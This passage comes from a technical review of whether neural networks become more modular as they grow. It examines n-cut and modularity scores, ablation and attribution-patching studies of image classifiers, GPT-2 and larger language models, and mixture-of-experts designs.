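Filan and colleagues also designed tasks that should favour modules, using images of two narrow digits side by side. In one version the digits always matched, and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by reading each half separately. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.11 for matching digits and 0.72 for sums. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the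 two gaps were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.41.

A task with separate parts can make a network more modular, but a network can also become modular without one. The researchers trained some networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task that has no subproblems but is small enough to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels. After pruning, their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled versions, a larger gap than for real digits. A low n-cut therefore shows that a network has learned something, but not that it has divided its task into parts.

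Training networks on more varied images had no consistent effect. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained on a mixture of digits and photographs had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either alone. These results are at best weak support for the idea that large networks become modular because they perform more kinds of tasks.

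### ImageNet models

Other researchers had trained the largest networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Filan and colleagues did not prune these networks. They found that each was more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself.

The n-cuts themselves do not look like good evidence for the size hypothesis, even though the largest networks were also the most reliably modular. The table lists the networks by the number of parameters outside their fully connected layers, because the graphs leave those layers out. The parameter counts are the standard ones for these designs.

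| | All parameters (millions) | Outside fully connected layers (millions) | n-cut | Shuffled average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 14.7 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 20.0 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.06 |
| Inception-V3 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 0.06 |

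The n-cut falls almost steadily as the networks get larger. But the n-cut of the shuffled versions falls in the same way, so nearly all of the trend comes from the networks' architecture rather than from what they learned. The larger networks in the table are mostly deeper, and depth alone makes a graph easier to divide. Inception-V3 also has parallel branches by design. The gap in n-cut between trained and shuffled networks shrinks from 0.61 to 0.06 or less.

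There is no trend in either column when the networks are sorted by total parameter count instead. The two VGG networks move to the end, and their n-cuts are close to that of ResNet-18, the smallest network. About 124 million of VGG-16's parameters are in fully connected layers that the graph leaves out, so the n-cut doesn't measure those layers' modularity.

VGG-16 appears in both sets of experiments with the same arrangement of convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with dropout and a penalty on squared weights had an average n-cut of 8.36, which makes them slightly less modular than their shuffled versions, at 8.25. On ImageNet, the n-cut was 7.80, clearly more modular than the shuffled versions, at 8.21. The number of convolutional weights is about the same, so the difference must come from the images, the training method or chance. ImageNet is a much harder task, which fits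 the suggestion that modules form when a network has little capacity to spare, but one network is not enough to test that.

Filan also told the 2022 group about a repeat with a different measure, which found no modularity beyond chance. The group mentioned it only in a footnote, without naming the measure or giving any figures, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it. But the gaps in the larger ImageNet models are so small that a change of measure could easily remove the effect.

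### Do the groups have distinct functions?

A group of strongly connected neurons might not have a distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for distinct functions in several of the same designs. They divided the neurons of the small networks into 16 groups and those of the ImageNet models into 32, then split each group by layer. They compared each resulting piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

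The first test disabled each group of neurons and measured how much accuracy fell. It covered five networks, each divided in four ways, two based on weights and two on how neurons' activity correlated. In 19 of the 20 cases, unusually many groups were important compared with random sets of neurons. But the average group was clearly more important than a random one in only five cases, four of which were VGG-16 on ImageNet. The method therefore found some important groups among many ordinary ones.

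Dividing the whole network by weights produced groups that were, on average, about 1.5 times as important as a random set in VGG-16 on ImageNet, but about half as important in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Here too, two networks with the same convolutional layers gave opposite results, although the number of groups also differed.

Hod and colleagues then tested whether the neurons in a group responded to related features. If they do, one image should be able to excite them all, so the researchers used an optimiser to create an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. This worked better for the groups than for random sets of neurons in the fully connected networks, in most of the CIFAR-10 tests and in both ImageNet VGG models, but not in the small convolutional networks. In the ImageNet models the advantage was only about 10 to 20 per cent.

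The groups of neurons mostly did not specialise in particular classes. Disabling a group rarely harmed the classes much more unevenly than disabling random neurons did. The groups seem to handle features that many classes share, such as a texture or a shape. When Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two digits placed side by side, almost every first-layer group responded mainly to one half of the image. So the groups can match the parts of a task if the task has clear parts.

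#### Looking at weights instead of neurons

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue for looking for modules in weights rather than neurons, because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. Their method starts from a function rather than a division of the network. They freeze a trained network, choose part of its task, and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. A penalty on keeping weights leaves only those that the chosen part needs.

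Researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they use the same weights each time they perform the same function. The networks did the first to some extent but not the second. In one test, a network had to perform two separate additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. It learned a separate adder for each, although one adder could have done both. When the researchers removed the weights for the first addition, accuracy on it fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent.

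Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contained a collection of smaller networks, each able to do the addition. When they removed the weights for one addition from only the hidden layers, the network still got about 90 per cent of both additions right.

A larger network has room for more copies. In another experiment, a network learned a series of tasks, each with the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different order, and the researchers froze the weights that each task used. Later tasks hardly reused the frozen weights until a layer ran out of free ones. Extra parameters could therefore increase the number of separate parts in a network by giving it space to spare. This is almost the opposite of Bushnaq's explanation, in which parts separate because the optimiser can no longer handle their interactions. If the parts are duplicates, a count of modules would also overstate how finely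 the network divides its work.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that only one class used. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, which removed the weights that only the tenth needed. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent, with little effect on the others. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100 per cent for some classes. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the networks tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

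These results don't contradict those of Hod and colleagues, who grouped neurons by their connections. The weights that only one class needs may be spread across many groups of neurons, so a network could be highly specialised in this way and still have a low Q. The comparison with ResNet-110 might suggest that larger networks specialise more, but the two networks differ in design and training as well as size. Dropout also strengthened the effect in the simple network.

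### Training networks to be modular

If large networks needed modules to learn, a modular starting point should help them. Filan and colleagues tested this by giving each hidden neuron one of ten labels before training. In the fully connected networks, they multiplied the weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and the weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6, then trained the networks as usual.

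The networks reached the same accuracy as before, and much of the modular structure remained. After pruning, the average n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.88 from an ordinary start. So these networks have modular solutions that are just as accurate, and gradient descent can stay near one if it starts there. From an ordinary start, it reaches a less modular one. A milder version of the method had little effect on the small convolutional networks.

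Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, rewarded modularity throughout training. They measured it in one layer of weights at a time, as

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With *k* equal groups, the *C* expected by chance is 1/*k*. They first scored an ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Even with only two groups, the best division they found had a *C* of about 0.6. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance, as Q does, leaves about 0.1. They describe such groups as highly enmeshed.

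Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded a high *C* for four arbitrarily chosen groups of neurons. The CIFAR-10 network became modular and still classified more than 95 per cent of the images in each class correctly. Some groups could recognise a class almost alone, such as one for ships and another for trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network specialised in classes too, so separating the groups had not made them more specialised. In Gemma, a Google language model that they trained on chemistry questions, separation produced no specialised groups and lowered performance.

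Modularity did make the image classifier simpler in another way. For each class, the researchers removed every connection that the network could do without. The part that remained was, on average, 61 per cent larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The missing connections between groups are too few to explain this directly, since they account for only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Training seems to have reorganised the rest of the network as well.

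## What do language models show?

Language models should suit the question better than image classifiers. Developers often release the same design in several sizes, trained on much the same data, so researchers can vary the parameter count while keeping most other things constant. But nobody seems to have published Q for a whole family of such models. The closest study reports Q for one small model, then tracks one of its modules in larger models. Most of the other evidence is functional and comes from disabling neurons or recording when they are active.

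### Q for the attention heads of GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed Q for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The nodes are its 144 attention heads, in 12 layers. Wang decided which heads to connect using the edge weight described earlier, here called *C*, which is high if a later head reads from the directions that an earlier one writes to.

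An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then uses the results to weight the values it copies from those positions. A head in an earlier layer can influence the queries, the keys or the values, so each pair of heads in different layers has three possible connections. GPT-2 has 9,504 such pairs, which makes 28,512 possible connections.

If the directions were random, *C*² would average 1/768, because the residual stream has 768 dimensions. After training, 47 per cent of the connections are clearly stronger than that. A graph that included all of them would be very dense, so Wang kept only those that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they cross. The test is

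*z* = (*C* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median covers all connections of the same type and distance, and MAD is the typical (median) gap between *C* and that median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. With a cut-off that should admit at most about 5 per cent false positives, 1,051 connections remained.

Two heads share an edge if at least one of their three connections passed the test, and the edge's weight is how many passed. The main connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 edges. The Louvain algorithm divided it into five modules of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Over ten runs, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine runs produced five modules.

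A random graph would probably score about the same. The average head has 10.8 edges, and by Reichardt and Bornholdt's rule of 0.97/√*d*, a random graph with that average degree has a Q of about 0.30. The rule is only approximate here, because the edges have different weights and some heads have many more edges than others. Wang does not report Q for shuffled versions of the graph, so the score alone is not evidence that GPT-2 is modular. Bushnaq's local interaction basis also revealed no modules in this model, although that analysis used directions instead of heads.

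The division looks less arbitrary than one would expect from the score. The other nine runs had an average agreement of 0.84 with the first, on an index where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means chance agreement. The depth effect is also unlikely to explain the modules. A network whose only structure is its layers divides into bands of neighbouring layers, but each of Wang's modules spans at least eight of the twelve layers.

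### What one of the modules does

Wang tested the module of 30 heads, which contained GPT-2's five strongest induction heads in all ten runs. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or word fragment) and copies the token that followed it. Wang measured this ability by giving the model a block of 128 random tokens twice in a row. The average loss was 12.6 on the first block, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 300,000, and 0.2 on the second, equivalent to a probability of about 80 per cent.

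Wang then froze the output of every head in the module at its average value, so these heads no longer responded to the text. The loss on the second block rose to 11.8, which means the model lost 94.7 per cent of the benefit of copying. Freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, typically removed only 1.9 per cent of that benefit.

The graph also identified heads that a search for induction heads would have missed. Freezing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent of the benefit, and freezing the other 25 removed 72.9 per cent. The effects sum to more than 100 per cent, so the two groups probably depend on each other or share some functions.

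This is good evidence that one module does a recognisable job, but it is not a double dissociation. Wang chose the module because its function was already known and did not test the other four. Freezing the module also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so it does more than copy random tokens, although some of that rise may occur because ordinary text also requires copying.

#### The same module in larger models

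Wang repeated the test on other models, each time using the module that contained most of the strongest induction heads.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Heads in the module | Copying lost without the module | Copying lost without as many random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 144 | 30 (21%) | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 384 | 47 (12%) | 93.4% | 2.0% |
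| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 720 | 184 (26%) | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 144 | 25 (17%) | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1,024 | 443 (43%) | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. Wang also tested GPT-Neo, but removing random heads from that model destroyed 63.5 per cent of the copying, so the result is weak evidence about its modules.

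The copying module grew faster than the number of heads in both GPT-2 and Pythia. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2, the number of heads rose fivefold and the module grew sixfold. In the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in many sizes, the number of heads rose sevenfold and the module grew almost eighteenfold. If larger networks needed more modules to keep the number of interactions per parameter down, the copying module should have stayed at roughly 30 heads while other modules appeared around it.

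However, the module may not really have grown that much. Because of the resolution limit, maximising Q merges more real modules as a graph gets larger, and each size comes from a single Louvain run. Another control for Pythia-2.8B suggests that its module is too big. Some layers had too few heads outside the module for a matched random set, so Wang filled the gaps with 222 of the module's own heads. Freezing this mixed set destroyed 90.5 per cent of the copying. The outside heads hardly matter, so about half of the module must have been enough to cause most of the effect.

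Redundancy seems to increase with size within the GPT-2 family. Freezing the five strongest induction heads removed 60.8 per cent of the copying in the small model, but only 4.7 per cent in the medium one and 3.6 per cent in the large one. This fits the earlier suggestion that larger networks have room for more copies of the same function. But in Pythia-2.8B, five of the 1,024 heads still accounted for 41.3 per cent of the copying.

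Wang gives Q only for GPT-2 small. Calculating it for the other models would be quick, since mapping even Pythia-6.9B takes 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But comparing the models would require shuffled graphs as a baseline, because the models' graphs differ in density. About 7.6 per cent of the possible connections in Pythia-2.8B passed the test, compared with 3.7 per cent in GPT-2 small, and the average head in Pythia-2.8B has between 75 and 225 edges. A random graph that dense would have a Q of only about 0.06 to 0.11. Raw Q could therefore be lower in Pythia-2.8B than in GPT-2 small even if the larger model were more modular.

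Wang reports one measure of separation at several model sizes. Two attention heads are "avoidant" if the later one reads from the earlier one less than it would if their directions were random. Averaged over the three types of connection, the share of avoidant pairs falls from 42 per cent in GPT-2 small to 35 per cent in medium and 30 per cent in large. In Pythia it falls from 35 per cent at 160 million parameters to 25 per cent at 2.8 billion and 21 per cent at 6.9 billion. If the parts of larger models were more separate, one would expect this share to rise. But the measure doesn't account for which heads avoid which, so it can't show whether avoidance occurs between modules or within them.

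Training produces both the strong connections and the avoidance. In untrained models, almost every pair is at chance level. In Pythia, the strong connections appear within the first thousand training steps, and most of the avoidance develops later. This fits the idea that the structure comes from optimisation, but it doesn't show that difficulty handling many parameters is the reason.

Copying also depends on shared directions in the residual stream, which a graph of heads does not show. Wang looked for directions that many heads use and that carry information about position. Deleting two of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions destroyed 92.3 per cent of the copying, and deleting two of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 destroyed 89.5 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, which is severe damage to the whole model. The heads seem to share a few channels that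 are essential at every size tested, so even well-separated modules of heads might not be independent.

### Do different abilities use different neurons?

Han and colleagues started with the models' abilities rather than their connections. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

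To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used a method called attribution patching. It gives each neuron the score

(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × slope

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activity on the two prompts, and the slope is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activity. Suppose the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are". A neuron that responds to "keys" but not to "key" has a large difference in activity, but it scores highly only if it also pushes the model towards "are".

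For each task, Han and colleagues listed the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Two random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so tasks in different domains share, on average, about 60 times as many important neurons as expected by chance.

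The researchers also disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, by replacing their activity with that from the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language was the most separate domain, as disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

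| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Ratio of accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 | 8.5 |

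Neither ratio rises with size. A 32-billion-parameter model has the highest value for both, and the 24- and 70-billion-parameter models share the lowest overlap ratio. Comparing models from the same company doesn't show a consistent trend either. From the smaller to the larger model, the overlap ratio falls from 4.8 to 4.1 for Qwen and rises from 3.5 to 4.3 for Mistral.

The comparison is rough, partly because the models did not all do the same tasks. Han and colleagues included a task only if the model got both prompts right at least 60 per cent of the time, which left 35 tasks for OLMo 2 and all 46 for Qwen2.5-72B. The overlap ratio also depends on the choice of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. It would average 5.4 with the top 0.05 per cent and 1.4 with the top 5 per cent, so the separation is strongest among the few most influential neurons. If a task needs about the same number of neurons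 in any model, a fixed percentage would include more marginal neurons in a larger model and lower its ratio, which could hide a real increase in specialisation.

This study can't show whether the number of modules grows either, because the researchers set the number of task groups to four. When they grouped the tasks automatically by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on the same agreement index as before. They did not measure how the neurons are wired. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so dividing the model by layers would not separate them.

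### Is it size, ability or training?

The same method found much less separation in GPT-2 small. Its overlap ratio was 2.7, and when Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, it fell to 1.6, barely distinguishable from chance. So GPT-2 small separates language from the other tasks but hardly separates the different kinds of reasoning.

This result could reflect either GPT-2's size or its inability to do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 has about 200 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the other six models. It also got both prompts right only 3 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both. Han and colleagues conclude that modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks.

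A simpler explanation may be that GPT-2's answers don't depend on the difference between the prompts. Attribution patching is meant to find neurons that make the model change its answer. In that case there may be no such neurons, and the top of the list will be mostly noise. GPT-2 might still have separate groups of neurons for physical and social vocabulary. The result is evidence that GPT-2 lacks these reasoning abilities, but weaker evidence that a small model with those abilities would lack modules.

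GPT-2 also learned from far less text than the modern models, all of which had further training to follow instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could test a small modern model on tasks it can solve, or follow one large model through training and check whether the modules appear when it learns to solve the tasks.

#### Specialisation within model families

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured specialisation in 20 models, including several from the same families. They wrote questions about 525 people, places, events and other subjects with Wikipedia articles. For each subject, they found the neurons that were much more or less active than on unrelated questions, switched them off, and tested the model again. Their score is

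|accuracy on other subjects − accuracy on this subject| / original accuracy

with both accuracies in the numerator measured after the neurons are off. A model that loses only what it knew about Barack Obama scores high, while one that forgets everything equally scores zero.

Within the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, the gap between the two accuracies tended to peak higher in more advanced models. A model can be more advanced because it is newer or better trained, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Across all 20 models, the score correlated with accuracy on the questions at 0.92, and more recent models usually scored higher.

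Some of this correlation comes from the formula. The main test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. If a model starts at 40 per cent, switching off neurons can lower its accuracy on a subject by about 15 points at most, and the score can't go much above 15/40, or 0.38. For a model that starts at 80 per cent, the limit is 55/80, or 0.69. Models that know more can therefore score higher even if their knowledge is no better separated. But Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with open-ended questions, where guessing helps little, so the formula probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

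They also changed specialisation without changing size, by training two 7-billion-parameter models further on new knowledge and controlling which parameters stored it. Storing similar knowledge in the same place improved the models' performance on knowledge tasks. Stronger models might therefore be more specialised because training has made better use of their parameters, and a well-trained small model could also become more specialised.

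In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that some neurons become more specialised as language models grow, while others do not. They compared models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of text. They looked for pairs of neurons, one from each of two separately trained models, that were each other's closest match in activity. They call these Rosetta Neurons because both neurons in a pair seem to represent the same thing.

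The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as *N*^0.5 to *N*^0.7, where *N* is the total number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta Neurons, but their share of the total is a fifth as large. As models grew, these neurons became more selective and more specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics, while the rest remained less selective. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size.

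A larger model can contain more specialised neurons even though a smaller fraction of its neurons is shared across models. This may be why different studies of size disagree. A study of only the most distinctive neurons could find a clear increase, while an average over the whole network might show none. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by competition for space. The most useful features get their own neurons, but the number of less useful features that have to share neurons grows faster. This explanation concerns how much a model has to represent, whereas Bushnaq's concerns how hard its parameters are to optimise. A neuron that responds to only one thing is not necessarily part of a separate module.

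Two narrower studies reached different conclusions. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that neurons that help models predict rare words become more specialised in larger models. These neurons work together but do not form a cluster in the network, which is another reason why functional specialisation need not show up in Q. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined neurons whose activity predicts that a model is making something up. It measured how much worse they predict this on a different subject, with a larger gap meaning more specialised neurons. The gap was 0.20 in a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.29 at 3.8 billion, 0.25 at 7 billion and 0.16 at 8 billion. These models come from different families and cover a narrow range of sizes, so differences in design could easily hide an effect of size.

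### Searching for modules without choosing the tasks

Han and colleagues' results depend on their choice of tasks. Another approach is to collect the neurons that matter for each of many ordinary texts, find which ones keep appearing together, and only then ask what they do. Shilov, Fel and colleagues, including Bushnaq, did this for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

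For each of ten million prompts, one study listed the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. In its graph, two neurons share an edge if they appear together on these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The study divided the graph at six resolutions with the Leiden algorithm, optimizing the constant Potts model instead of Q.

One of the groups contains six neurons in six layers that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predictions are the same and grows as they differ more. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions after "an" by a median of 4.99. The researchers then removed all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of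 all prompts. This changed the predictions by only 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups of neurons. Some close brackets, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", or do multiplication. Many have fewer than ten neurons, spread across two or three layers. Removing one neuron from the "an" group has almost no effect, but removing several does serious damage, so the remaining neurons seem to compensate for the loss of one but not of several.

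These groups explain only part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group could explain the contribution of at least one layer. The figure was 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or on groups the search missed. The researchers pooled overlapping groups from all six resolutions, so the thousands of groups are not all separate modules. They studied only one model, so they could not compare models of different sizes. The method would suit such a comparison, because the constant Potts model has no resolution limit under one formal definition.

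The groups are also much more specific than Han and colleagues' domains. A model could have a few broad divisions between language and kinds of reasoning, with thousands of tiny groups inside them. The number of modules would then depend mainly on the level of detail a researcher chose, so a study comparing models of different sizes would have to use the same level for all of them.

At a coarser level, specialisation can be hard to see. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama and two models derived from it, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. The nodes in their network were large blocks of weights. They pruned the models to see which blocks mattered for which test questions, labelled the questions with the cognitive skills they require, and connected blocks that supported similar skills. They then grouped the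 blocks using the Louvain algorithm.

Each group had its own mix of skills, but these mixes did not match the categories psychologists use, such as memory and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models further on particular skills. Changing only the group of blocks associated with a skill worked no better than changing the same number of randomly chosen blocks, and changing all the blocks worked best. They compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised regions depend heavily on each other.

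The difference in scale between blocks and neurons could explain why this seems to contradict Han and colleagues. In their models, the neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same layers. A large block would contain neurons for several domains, so pruning or training it would affect them all. Retraining random blocks for a task also doesn't show that the original model did the task there, since a network may learn a skill in a new place even if it previously kept it elsewhere.

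### Models trained to be modular

Developers can also build separate parts into a language model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Although this design looks modular, the experts need not have roles that people would recognise. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that experts in a standard model of this kind tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. Texts on any subject contain both, so the model needs most of its experts for every task.

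EMO changes how the router learns. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so experts that work together come to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or health, without anyone labelling the documents. The pool size varies at random so that the finished model works with many or few experts.

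The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both have 128 experts per layer and 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any token. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the models on exam questions about it.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the standard model |
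|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

With all their experts, the two models scored about the same on general knowledge exams, with 42.8 per cent for EMO and 42.4 per cent for the standard model. EMO did slightly worse on some other tests, including school mathematics, where it scored 12.0 per cent and the standard model scored 13.9 per cent.

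These two models differ greatly in functional modularity at the same parameter count, so size can't explain the difference. In the standard model, 14 billion parameters and ready-made experts were not enough to produce modules that work alone. But the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of size, or one that appears only in much larger models. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to train the standard version at several sizes, keep the same share of each model's experts, and see whether the larger models lose less accuracy.
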